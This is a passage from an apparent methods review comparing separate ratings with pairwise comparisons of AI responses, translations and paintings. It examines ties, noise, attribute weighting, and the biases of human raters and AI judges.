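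Comparison can also change which answer wins. For example, one answer about caring for a houseplant might be a point better on clarity, while another is a point better on the number of tips, with 12 instead of 9. If separate evaluation gives clarity a weight of 0.5 and the number of tips 0.2, the clearer answer leads by 0.3. If comparison raises the weight on the number of tips to 0.8 and leaves clarity at 0.5, the longer list leads by 0.3. Raising both weights by the same factor would have widened the gap without changing the winner. The evaluability hypothesis predicts uneven increases, because clarity is easier to judge without a comparison than the number of tips is.

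The model does not determine which weights are right. Raters who see one answer may give too little weight to something important, as people did with the number of birds saved. The clearest error is giving weight to an attribute that should have none, such as an assertive tone in the formatting test by Tripathi and colleagues.

An overall label doesn't show which attribute's weight changed. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* had experts judge brush technique, color, composition and artistic conception separately, as well as overall quality, partly because people who agree about each aspect can still disagree overall if they weight the aspects differently. Researchers could collect similar ratings for AI responses and estimate how strongly each attribute predicts the overall score in joint and separate evaluation.

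### The format forces an answer

Thurstone's model has no ties. He assumed that even the faintest difference in impressions produces a choice, though he admitted this is probably not quite correct when differences are very small. In a more realistic model, the rater has a threshold and reports a tie when the perceived difference is below it. The threshold may reflect what the rater can detect or what the rater thinks is worth reporting.

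The next table applies different answer formats to the earlier example, in which A's true quality is 0.2 points higher and s = 1. The calculation for whole-number ratings assumes that impressions are equally likely to fall anywhere between two points on the scale. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| How raters answer | c | A ahead | Tie | B ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number ratings with independent errors | 0 | 42% | 27% | 31% |
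| Whole-number ratings with correlated errors | 0.9 | 29% | 62% | 10% |
| Choice with a tie option and a threshold of 0.5 | 0.9 | 25% | 69% | 6% |
| Forced choice, following faint impressions | 0.9 | 67% | – | 33% |
| Forced choice, guessing below the threshold | 0.9 | 60% | – | 40% |

Removing the tie option raises the share of decisive labels from 31% to 100%, even though the raters' impressions are the same. But A's share of the decisive labels falls from 81% with a tie option to 67% or 60% without one. Forcing a choice can therefore produce more decisive labels but a smaller preference margin among them.

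A coarse rating scale instead reduces the number of winners. With correlated errors, 38% of the pairs receive different whole-number ratings, compared with 63% if raters can use half points. The table also shows that independent errors create more apparent winners than correlated ones, because a strict rater and a generous rater often give different scores to equally good responses. Noise cancelling may partly explain why the translators in Song and colleagues' experiment produced more ties when they marked errors side by side.

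Statisticians have added ties to the Bradley–Terry model in two main ways. P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper introduced a threshold in 1967. Let a = exp(rA) and b = exp(rB), where rA and rB are the two responses' scores. In the version that *The Rao-Kupper Model* (2023) explains, the probabilities are:

P(A wins) = a/(a + θb)

P(tie) = (θ² - 1)ab/((a + θb)(b + θa))

The natural logarithm of θ is the threshold. When θ is 1, the threshold is zero and ties never occur. Roger Davidson proposed a simpler formula in 1970, which *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* applied to its experts' choices:

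P(A wins) = a/(a + b + ν√(ab))

P(tie) = ν√(ab)/(a + b + ν√(ab))

A larger ν means raters are more inclined to call ties. In both models, ties are most common when the scores are equal, but the models differ in how they split the decisive labels. Suppose A would win 60% of forced choices, and half of all comparisons between equally good responses would end in a tie. The Rao–Kupper model (with θ = 3) predicts that A wins 33% of the time, B wins 18% and the rest are ties, so A receives 65% of the decisive labels. Davidson's model (with ν = 2) predicts 30% for A and 20% for B, so A's share remains 60%. Researchers could test which model is more accurate by giving a tie option to a random half of their raters.

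Real votes fit the general pattern. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) examined pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes on Arena. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all pairs and 21.1% among those with a preference margin of 0.10 or less. Neither statistical model allows for differences between raters unless each rater has a separate threshold. The painting experts who called ties more often tended to agree less with the group, so some of their ties may have hidden real differences.

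*Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) extends the same idea to graded preferences, using a model in which several cut points divide the perceived difference into categories such as "mild" and "strong." With two categories it becomes the Bradley–Terry model, and with three the Rao–Kupper model. The paper applies the model to a 1950s experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon on a seven-option scale. Of the 300 judgments, 43 expressed no preference and 52 only a mild one. The share of decisive labels is therefore 86% if every preference counts as a win, but 68% if only moderate and strong preferences count.

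### Telling the mechanisms apart

A win rate can't show whether noise cancelled or the weights changed, because it depends only on the size of the gap relative to the noise. Response A wins 67.3% of the time either when the gap is 0.2 and the correlation between errors, c, is 0.9, or when the gap is 0.63 and the errors are independent. Researchers therefore need scores from joint and separate evaluation, and choices with and without a tie option.

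| Mechanism | Average rated gap, together compared with alone | Forced choices on control pairs | Effect of adding a tie option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise cancels | Same average, less spread | No consistent winner | Doesn't change the average rated gap |
| Weights change | Larger if the responses differ on the affected attribute | The response with the irrelevant feature wins consistently | The preference remains if it exceeds the threshold |
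| The format forces an answer | No change | Winners are nearly random and often change on repetition | Many decisive labels become ties |

More than one mechanism can operate at once, because noise affects which response wins and the format affects how often there is a winner. Researchers can use the scores to predict the choices and check whether noise cancelling is enough to explain a result. If raters who score both responses produce an average gap of 0.2 in A's favor, with a standard deviation of 0.45, about 67% of comparable raters should choose A when forced to pick one. A win rate of 80% would suggest that the choice format changed how raters judged the responses.

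A larger average gap isn't enough to show that the weights changed, because people may spread their answers across the scale to show which option they prefer, as in the poem study. Spreading would multiply the gap and the noise by the same amount, so it wouldn't change the win rate or create a consistent winner where raters perceive no average difference. If one response consistently wins because of an irrelevant feature, that is better evidence, but raters may give the feature just as much weight when they see one response alone. Comparison is responsible only if the feature has a larger effect when they see both responses.

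Forcing raters to choose can also produce a consistent winner if they break ties with a simple rule, such as picking the friendlier response. If that preference disappears once they can declare a tie, friendliness was probably only a tiebreaker, but if it remains, they are treating friendliness as a real advantage.

Repeating a pair helps identify guesses. A rater who guesses in a forced choice will pick the same response twice about half the time. The painting experts, who had a tie option and judged pairs of varying difficulty, gave the same answer on 78% to 93% of repeated pairs. Researchers should swap the positions of the responses in half of the repetitions, since a rater who always picks the one on the left would otherwise look perfectly consistent. Repetition is less useful for detecting a small real difference. If A wins 67.3% of the time and errors are independent between occasions,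 the two answers will match only 56% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. If raters have opposite tastes, such as for short and long answers, the overall vote may be evenly split even though each rater's choices repeat.

These tests need many judgments. Lee estimates that a 90% chance of detecting a preference at the 5% significance level requires about 2.63 / m² decisive labels, where m is the win rate minus 50%. The test therefore needs about 260 decisive labels if an irrelevant feature wins 60% of them, and about 1,050 if it wins 55%. An even-looking split on 50 control pairs is weak evidence that comparison has no effect.

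## Studies in which people both rated and compared the same items

Bansal and colleagues collected both ratings and comparisons of the same AI responses and found that the two disagreed about 60% of the time. In most of these disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Random error could explain many of the disagreements, so the 60% figure is not strong evidence that comparison changes people's judgments.

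### Ratings and comparisons of 500 pairs

The responses came from Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023 that is very weak by current standards. Its answers averaged about 50 words. MTurk workers judged 500 pairs of responses. Thirteen compared the two responses in each pair and could call them equal, while another 13 rated responses one at a time from 1 to 7.

Four workers judged each item in each format, and the main analysis used three of them. Bansal and colleagues averaged the three ratings of each response and rounded the average to a whole number. If both responses got the same number, the pair counted as a tie. For comparisons, they took the majority vote, or picked a label at random if the three workers gave three different answers.

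| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 wins | Comparison: response 2 wins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 40.8% |
| Ratings: response 1 higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 29.1% |
| Ratings: response 2 higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
| Total | 30.9% | 32.0% | 37.1% | 100% |

The two formats gave different labels for 59.4% of the pairs, but only 14.2% had opposite winners. In another 27.5%, the ratings tied but the comparison had a winner, and in 17.5%, the ratings had a winner but the comparison tied. These last two mismatches partly offset each other, so ties were only about 10 points less common in comparisons (30.9%) than in ratings (40.8%). This net difference is the relevant figure for judging whether comparison produces too many decisive labels. With 500 pairs, its margin of error is about 6 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely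 to explain it.

Noise probably accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. The labels matched for 40.6% of the pairs, not much more than the 33% or so that would have matched by chance, given how often each format produced ties and winners.

People who did the same task also disagreed a lot. Bansal and colleagues checked how well a fourth worker's comparisons matched the majority label of the other three. They gave one point for a match and half a point if only one of the two labels was a tie, and the score was 62.7%. Applying the same scoring to the table above gives 63.1% for ratings against comparisons. Labels therefore differed about as much between formats as between one worker and a group doing the same task. The format may still have had some effect, because the ratings and comparisons were both group labels, which are less noisy than one worker's and so should have matched more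 often.

The rate of disagreement hardly changed when Bansal and colleagues selected a different three of the four workers (the standard deviation was 1.6 points), so it's unlikely that a few unusual workers caused the result. Noise could still have caused it, because random errors would also produce a steady rate across 500 pairs.

One of their published examples shows how easily the two formats can produce opposite winners. The task was to write a question about how often an event happens, using a sentence about a counter-attack by Dayak warriors. Both responses asked how often the warriors had counter-attacked, in slightly different words. Response 1 was rated 6, 7 and 5, and response 2 was rated 7, 6 and 7, so response 2 led by 7 to 6 after averaging and rounding. In the comparison, response 1 won by two votes to one. If one of those two voters had chosen differently, the formats would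 have agreed.

### Why comparisons had fewer ties

Rounding alone may explain the 10-point difference. The average of three whole-number ratings can be 5.67, 6 or 6.33, and all of these round to 6, so rounding turned many small differences into ties. Without rounding, the ratings would have produced fewer ties, possibly fewer than the comparisons did.

The top of the scale could have had a similar effect. Workers gave a large share of the responses a perfect 7. Someone who thought two responses both deserved a 7, but that one was a little better, could show that preference in a comparison but not in separate ratings.

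The comparison task also discouraged ties, because the label on the tie button included the words "Use Sparingly." A rater who saw no meaningful difference might have chosen a winner to comply. Ties were very rare under a similar instruction in *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), where annotators compared human and AI tutors on four qualities, such as empathy and conciseness. The researchers told them to use "Both are Equal" only when absolutely necessary, and the first five of the 35 annotators chose it 5 times in 600 judgments.

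By contrast, in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators marked 39 of 96 pairs of answers (41%) as equally good. The two studies used different material, so the gap between tie rates of 1% and 41% doesn't measure the effect of the instructions. But a gap this wide means other studies shouldn't expect to find the 31% tie rate in Bansal and colleagues' comparisons.

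Comparisons named a winner for 67% of the pairs with equal ratings and 70% of those with different ratings. If equal ratings reliably identified near-identical pairs, the equally rated pairs should have had far more ties than the others. Perhaps people who compare responses look for a winner however close the pair is, as the inflation hypothesis suggests. Or the rounded ratings may have been too noisy to show which pairs were close. The study had no control pairs, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

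Some evidence suggests that the disagreements involved closer pairs. The average difference in ratings was 1.58 points when both formats named the same winner and 1.28 when they named opposite winners. After rounding, any difference must be at least 1 point, so 1.28 is close to the minimum. Workers' comparisons were also more evenly split on pairs where the formats disagreed. Random errors would produce both patterns, since they change the winner most easily when two responses are close in quality.

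GPT-3.5-Turbo showed a similar drop in ties, from 57.4% in ratings to 47.1% in comparisons, across about 42,000 pairs. However, its ties in comparisons reflected unstable choices, so ties may have fallen for different reasons in the model and in people.

### Different priorities or a larger gap?

Bansal and colleagues also asked separate groups of workers to explain their ratings and comparisons for 50 pairs. One task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, using the word "peeling," but neither response included a blank. Workers who saw the responses separately gave response 1 scores of 4, 4 and 5, and response 2 scores of 2, 1 and 2. Several listed the rules that response 2 had broken. But two out of three workers who saw both responses preferred response 2. One said it managed to make a riddle out of the task, and called response 1 "kind of boring in comparison."

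This fits the model in which comparison changes how much weight people give each attribute. Since both responses failed the task, workers who saw them together may have cared less about the rules and more about which response was livelier. The average ratings differed by 2.7 points and comparison reversed the order, so this is not a case of comparison inflating a small difference.

Comparison also did not consistently favor one kind of quality. In this example, workers preferred the denser response when comparing the two but penalized it when rating it alone. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with denser responses receiving higher ratings and accuracy mattering more in comparisons. A few explanations can show that people used different criteria, but not that comparison generally leads them to favor a particular quality.

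People showed no overall preference for longer responses in comparisons, although the evaluability hypothesis suggests that length might matter more there than in ratings. The chosen and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words. Ratings didn't rise with length either. However, the averages could also be equal if some people preferred longer responses and others preferred shorter ones, and the limit on response length left little room for the large differences common in today's chatbot answers.

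An experiment in an appendix comes closer to isolating the effect of showing responses together. Raters saw two responses at once and scored each from 1 to 7 instead of choosing between them. Bansal and colleagues converted these scores into winners and ties, then compared them with the results of the original separate ratings. The two sets of results disagreed for 58% of 500 pairs, almost the same rate as when people chose a winner.

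Bansal and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people focus on different qualities when they see two responses together. But the disagreement rate should be compared with how often two rounds of separate ratings would disagree with each other. In the earlier example with a true difference of 0.2 points, two independent rounds of whole-number ratings would disagree about 65% of the time with no change in presentation. A 58% rate is therefore not surprising when pairs are close and ratings are noisy.

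The appendix doesn't report whether the raters were people or an AI judge, though the number of pairs matches the human study. It also doesn't report how many side-by-side scores tied or how far apart the scores were. The result shows that the labels differed, but not whether side-by-side scoring made the differences in scores larger, smaller or less consistent.

No published experiment appears to have had people score near-identical AI responses on one scale while varying only whether they saw the responses together or alone. Such an experiment could settle whether comparison inflates small differences. The best available evidence comes from a study in which the same people both rated and compared items, and from research on translations and paintings.

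### The same raters in both formats

For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) recruited 33 students from a graduate computer science course and took 720 pairs of responses from a dataset published by Anthropic, half from its helpfulness collection and half from its harmlessness collection. Each student rated single responses from 1 to 5. The same student also compared those responses in pairs, at a different time and in a different order, choosing A, B or neither and stating whether the winner was a little or much better. Two students judged each pair.

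Because the same students did both tasks, differences between raters can't explain a mismatch between a student's ratings and their comparisons. But students may have remembered responses from the earlier task, which would tend to make the two formats look more alike.

Students had no preference in 20% of comparisons. Dsouza and Kovatchev say that this aligns with the ratings, but they don't give an exact share of ties for the ratings. A rough estimate is possible from their agreement figures. In ratings, 32% of pairs were tied for only one of the two students, so the average tie rate must have been at least 16%. It would have been 20% if the two students' ties were unrelated, and higher if they tended to tie the same pairs, as they did in comparisons, where 22% of pairs were tied for only one student. Ties may therefore have dropped modestly from ratings to comparisons, but there is no sign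 of a large drop.

The next table compares the results of Dsouza and Kovatchev with those of Bansal and colleagues. The figures for Dsouza and Kovatchev compare each student with themselves, while those for Bansal and colleagues compare two groups.

| Ratings against comparisons | Bansal and colleagues | Dsouza and Kovatchev |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 40.6% | 60% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% | 28% |
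| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 12% |

The share of opposite winners is similar in the two studies. Most of the difference in overall disagreement comes from ties, which depend heavily on the rating scale, the rounding and the instructions. This is another reason not to treat the earlier study's 60% disagreement as a general estimate of how much comparison changes people's judgments.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the students agreed with one another about as much in comparisons as in ratings. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa for which response was better was 0.40 in comparisons and 0.38 in ratings. Kappa for the numerical scores was 0.43 in comparisons, where the score combined the winner and the size of the preference, and 0.48 in ratings.

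Two students chose opposite winners for 19% of the pairs when comparing, but their ratings implied opposite winners for only 14%. If comparison had consistently drawn everyone to the same trivial feature, students should have agreed more when comparing. They might still have exaggerated small differences in opposite directions, for example if one liked caution and the other found it evasive.

The size of a student's preference in one format correlated only moderately (0.55) with its size in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev concluded that the two tasks may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing. They also found that the pairs on which students strongly disagreed were mostly different in the two formats.

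Both findings could also result from noise. A student's rating-based label matched the same student's comparison 60% of the time, while two different students' comparisons matched 59% of the time. No student repeated the same task, so we don't know how often students would make the same comparison judgment twice. If that figure were also about 60%, the change of format would explain none of the mismatch between students' ratings and their comparisons. With only two students per pair, one careless answer could also make a pair look controversial in one format but not the other.

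The study provides little evidence that comparison makes people name winners too often. It is less informative about whether comparison makes them exaggerate the size of differences, because "much better" has no fixed equivalent on a five-point scale. The study also didn't focus on near-identical pairs. Students called the winner much better in 36% of their comparisons, so many of the paired responses were probably quite different.

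### Translations judged alone and side by side

The translation experiment by Song and colleagues is a better test of the effect of presentation because the same translators marked errors both in single translations and in two translations side by side. It also suits the question of small differences because the researchers deliberately chose pairs of translation systems that an automatic measure had scored as similar in quality. They used five pairs for Chinese to English and five for English to German.

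| | Errors marked in one translation | Errors marked in two translations | Choice between two translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English to German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |
| Shared errors marked consistently, Chinese to English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Shared errors marked consistently, English to German | 45% | 79% | – |

The last two rows suggest why ties became more common. When two translations contained the same error, translators who saw them separately often marked it in one and missed it in the other, or marked different words. One translation then got a worse score for an error that both contained. Translators who saw the two together were much more likely to treat the shared error the same way, so comparison removed false differences between the translations.

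Choices may have produced the most ties because their scale was coarser, with only five options. That can't explain the rise in ties between the first two columns, where translators marked errors the same way both times.

The year between the two rounds of marking may have contributed, though, because consistency also improved for translations that never appeared together, rising from 27% to 47% for Chinese to English. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations side by side may have made the translators more alert to errors in general. The translators might also have gained experience over the year. For pairs that did appear together, consistency rose to 68%, so seeing both translations probably helped beyond any general improvement.

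Comparison did not generally widen the gaps between systems' scores. The gap averaged 0.14 across the ten pairs of systems in both separate and side-by-side error marking. Comparison increased the gap for four pairs, reduced it for four and left it unchanged for two. Some of the changes were substantial. One English-to-German gap rose from 0.24 to 0.43, and another fell from 0.08 to 0.01.

Song and colleagues adjusted the scores for how widely each translator's scores varied. If they did so separately for the two presentations, the adjustment would have hidden a uniform increase in all differences from this check, but not a tendency to exaggerate the gaps between similar systems more than other differences.

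One system appeared in two of the English-to-German pairs, which allowed a test for contrast effects. Its average score (lower is better) was −0.29 next to one competitor, −0.31 next to a human translation, and −0.27 when translators saw its work alone. The quality of the other translation apparently had little effect on how they judged this system, though a single case can't rule out such effects elsewhere.

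When translators chose between translations instead of marking errors, eight of the ten pairs of systems had a statistically reliable winner, compared with six in either form of error marking. In two of the Chinese-to-English pairs, the systems produced very similar text and separate marking found no reliable difference, but choosing gave a clear winner. This could equally mean that choosing inflated small differences or that it detected real differences that error marking missed.

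The English-to-German results showed the opposite. For one pair of systems with similar text, translators' separate marks showed a reliable difference, but their choices didn't. Translators called those translations tied 37% of the time when choosing and 17% when marking separately. Choosing made some small differences clearer and others disappear, so these results don't support a general rule that comparison makes near-equal options look different.

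The experiment shows that putting two texts side by side does not always inflate the differences between them. Inflation could still be more likely with chatbot responses, where raters give an overall impression. A translator marking errors must identify a specific mistake before lowering a score, which leaves less room for a vague preference for one style.

### Agreement does not rule out a shared bias

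In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, experts in Chinese painting were more consistent when they compared paintings than when they rated them. The fifteen experts were divided into three panels of five, and each panel judged 50 of the 150 paintings. They first rated the paintings one at a time from 1 to 5, then compared pairs of them after a two-day break.

The researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and calculated Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the experts produce the same ranking and close to 0 if their rankings are unrelated. W averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality judged. The difference was generally larger for subjective qualities, such as artistic conception, than for color.

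This difference partly reflects the amount of data. Each expert gave a painting one rating for each quality but compared it with other paintings about 24 times. Rankings from ratings also contained many ties, because 50 paintings shared five scores. Converting the ratings into winners and ties for the same pairs that the experts compared gives a closer match between the two methods. Comparisons still produced more agreement, but their advantage looked smaller. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of the pairs in comparisons and 28.7% in ratings.

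The experts always did the ratings first, so being more familiar with the paintings may have helped them in the comparisons. But the researchers had shown them reference paintings for each score, which they could look at again while rating. This should have made rating easier and reduced the advantage of comparison.

The next table brings together agreement between raters in the three studies. The measures differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

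| Material and measure | Separate judgments | Side-by-side choices |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot responses (Dsouza and Kovatchev), weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Paintings (*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*), Fleiss' kappa | 0.306 | 0.373 |
| Chinese-to-English translations (Song and colleagues), Krippendorff's alpha | 0.218 | 0.238 |
| English-to-German translations (Song and colleagues), Krippendorff's alpha | 0.235 | 0.240 |

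People agreed more when choosing than when rating in every row, but the difference was small except for paintings. Translators agreed more when they marked errors side by side, with an alpha of 0.251 for Chinese to English and 0.359 for English to German. This suggests that seeing both translations helped them more than switching from scores to choices. Song and colleagues think marking specific errors made the decision clearer, whereas translators who only chose a winner had to weigh accuracy and style at once.

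Higher agreement makes a label more reproducible, but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose raters judge 100 near-identical pairs of chatbot answers, and one answer in each pair has a few words in bold. The bold type makes no difference to readers. When raters score the answers separately, random errors decide which one comes out ahead, so two raters agree about half the time (ignoring ties). When they see the answers together, each rater picks the bold one 90% of the time. Two raters now agree on 82% of the pairs:

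0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

Correcting for chance doesn't solve the problem. If the bold answer appears equally often on the left and the right, the agreement expected by chance is 50%, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.64, much higher than in any of the studies above.

The same increase in agreement could occur if the answers in each pair differed in a way that mattered and comparison helped raters notice it. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from agreement alone, so they need other evidence of quality, such as Song and colleagues' review of the errors translators had missed in single translations.

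The painting study offers a weaker check. The researchers used discussions among experts to sort paintings into high, medium and low quality. When they drew one painting from each group, the rankings from comparisons put the three in the expected order 92% of the time, against 86% for ratings. This suggests that comparisons did more than increase agreement. But the groups also reflected expert opinion, so the experts' shared taste could affect both the groups and the comparisons. The test also reveals little about how experts judge near-identical paintings, because the three paintings came from different quality levels.

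### Unstable ratings of identical responses

Researchers can't treat every additional difference in comparisons as a sign of inflation, because separate ratings can be imprecise. Ghafouri and colleagues found this imprecision in PRISM, a collection of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and various language models. Participants rated responses by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect." According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), the software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number.

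Ghafouri and colleagues identified 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same response, from the same model and to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points. One participant gave scores of 89 and 15 to an accurate answer about burying a geocache (a container hidden for others to find). Another gave 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt. The average difference was 35 points, but the researchers had selected these cases for their large differences, so the average does not show how much ratings usually vary.

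The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference, mostly because the content was a greeting or a simple acknowledgment. They attributed another 14 to people forming a judgment on the spot and emphasizing different considerations each time. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. They attributed four cases to confusion or inattention and one to a real but unsettled opinion. These are the researchers' interpretations, since they didn't ask participants why their scores had changed.

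Another possible explanation is that scores depended on which other responses the participant was rating. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the same data, participants rated responses from up to four models at the start of a conversation and two more responses at each later turn, so PRISM scores are not ratings of responses seen alone. A plain greeting might look poor next to a warm and detailed one but excellent next to a response that makes no sense. Similarly, the outcome of 80 buyers in the poem study looked worse next to higher figures. Ghafouri and colleagues classified the cases by features such as the type of content and the quality of the response, but not by what else the participant was rating at the time.

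Other data suggest that changes in the competing responses are unlikely to be the full explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that they considered to have the same meaning but different wording. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 and 0 to two versions of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

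Because ratings are unstable, the choice of scale can make separate evaluation produce more or fewer winners than comparison, even if people judge the responses the same way. On a 100-point slider, even identical responses will rarely get exactly the same score twice, so almost every pair will have a winner. Rounded averages on a seven-point scale, as in the study by Bansal and colleagues, produce many ties. PRISM participants also rated several responses at once, so averaging more of their scores would reduce the noise but wouldn't turn them into separate evaluations.

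## Tests of AI judges on responses of equal quality

The studies of people who both rated and compared responses had no pairs known to be equal in quality. Tripathi and colleagues made such pairs and gave them to AI judges. The judges gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs when scoring them one at a time, but called only 2% to 7% of pairs ties when comparing them. This is strong evidence that these judges pick a winner too often in comparisons. It is weaker evidence that comparison creates the preference, because judges can also have a preference when scoring that a coarse scale hides.

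### Responses that follow the same instructions

Each of the 400 prompts combined a question with three formatting instructions. One prompt asked how to pay taxes and required exactly three paragraphs, bullet points in one of them, and the words "calculate," "file" and "conclusion." GPT-4 wrote the original responses and the assertive, wordy and flattering versions.

Four open models served as judges. For ratings, they scored a single response from 1 to 7 on how well it followed the formatting instructions. For comparisons, they answered A, B or C, where C meant a tie. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and combined the results, to reduce the effect of judges favoring the first or second position. For both tasks, they told the judges not to let length influence them.

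| Judge | Ties when comparing | Ties when scoring alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.3% | 88.0% |

Judges could call a tie, which was the correct answer for every pair, but they rarely did, so more than nine in ten comparisons were wrong. The larger model in each family did barely better than the smaller one. Judges tended to choose the rewritten response, which would not happen if they were guessing at random. An assertive tone swayed the larger judges most, while the smaller ones often favored wordiness.

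### What separate scores can hide

The high tie rates for ratings are harder to interpret. A response that follows every formatting instruction deserves a 7, the top score, so the judge can't rate an assertive version higher even if it favors that version.

Rounding could also hide small preferences. Tripathi and colleagues calculated each score as an average of the numbers 1 to 7, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each number. Two such averages would almost never be exactly equal, so the reported ties presumably depend on rounding.

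Another of their experiments helps rule out the ceiling as a full explanation. The researchers created responses that broke one, two or all three instructions, made them more assertive, and paired them with a response that followed every instruction. The two larger judges evaluated these pairs. Without the assertive tone, they generally identified the better response in both formats, especially when the other one broke several instructions. With the assertive tone, their accuracy fell sharply in comparisons, mainly when the assertive response broke only one or two instructions, but hardly changed in ratings.

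An assertive tone often outweighed a broken instruction in comparisons but made little difference in ratings. A ceiling on scores can't explain this, because a response that breaks an instruction has room to gain points. The result supports the model in which comparison changes the weight a judge gives to each attribute. Tone may still have affected ratings, since an assertive response could gain half a point and still score below the better one.

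Tripathi and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with answers from six older models. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer in one of the three styles, and asked the judge again. The judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers side by side, and in 9% when its ratings determined the winner.

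These rates don't directly measure how much more the judges cared about style in comparisons, because a flip is easier when the original margin is small. Suppose a judge values answer A at 6.6 and answer B at 6.4, and a rewrite adds 0.3 to B. In a comparison, B now wins. In whole-number ratings, A gets a 7 and B rises from 6 to 7, so they tie instead of flipping. The rewrite changed the judge's opinion by the same amount in both formats.

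Averaged over the four judges, the flip rates were also similar across styles: 35.5% for assertive rewrites, 35.2% for wordy ones and 34.9% for flattering ones. Something common to all the rewrites, such as better prose from a newer model, may therefore have caused many of the flips. Tripathi and colleagues describe no control in which o3-mini rewrote an answer without changing its style, or in which the judge saw the original pair a second time. MT-Bench also has no pairs of answers verified to be equal in quality, so some flips may have been reasonable.

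The researchers then tested whether style could change a ranking of the six models. They made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive and recalculated the rankings. All three climbed considerably when the ranking used comparisons and moved less when it used ratings. The ratings may have been harder to manipulate, but their original ranking wasn't sensible, because it placed GPT-4 among the low-ranked models even though it was the most capable of the six.

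Scoring has other biases that comparing doesn't. A judge that picks a score from a list of described options is in effect answering a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that an option's position in the list affected six judges' choices across four datasets.

### Ordinary and adversarial pairs

If comparison leads judges to overvalue superficial features, it should cause the most errors when the worse response looks better. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested this on pairs that people had already judged, using ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and 319 adversarial pairs from the LLMBar test. In each adversarial pair, one response follows the user's instruction and the other looks polished but doesn't. The next table shows how often each judge agreed with the human choice.

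| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scored alone | Ordinary pairs, compared | Adversarial pairs, scored alone | Adversarial pairs, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

For all four judges, comparison was more accurate than absolute rating on ordinary pairs but less accurate on adversarial pairs. The gap on adversarial pairs was 16 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo but only 2 points for GPT-4o, so stronger judges seem harder to mislead.

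Part of the difference in results between the two sets may come from how the researchers handled scores. For adversarial pairs, they used probability-weighted averages, which rarely tie. For ordinary pairs, they used the judge's score as given, so many responses could have tied even when people preferred one of them. A finer scale might have reduced the advantage of comparison on ordinary pairs.

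To find out why comparisons failed, Jeong and colleagues asked judges to describe the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before choosing. The researchers then read the explanations for 100 wrong choices. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse response and chosen it anyway. The judge may have given the flaw too little weight, although a model's written explanation doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Accuracy improved when judges analyzed each response separately before comparing them, a method called PRePair.

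These pairs show a related problem, that a superficial difference can hide a more important one. They don't test whether comparison inflates a trivial difference between equally good responses, because the responses in each pair differ in a way that matters.

### Louder and wordier speech

Researchers can change one property of an audio clip and leave everything else the same. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six AI judges of speech quality, five of which could compare clips. They raised the volume of 80 computer-generated clips by 6 decibels. They also used text-to-speech systems to produce 149 pairs of spoken sentences with the same meaning, one concise and one more richly worded. Another test used recordings of people reading the same sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices.

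Fifteen listeners compared a sample of the same kinds of clips. In the next table, a tie counts as half a win, so 0.5 means no overall preference.

| Clip tested against the original or neutral version | AI judges, average | AI judges, range | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louder | 0.578 | 0.541–0.616 | 0.612 |
| Richer wording | 0.707 | 0.570–0.846 | 0.547 |
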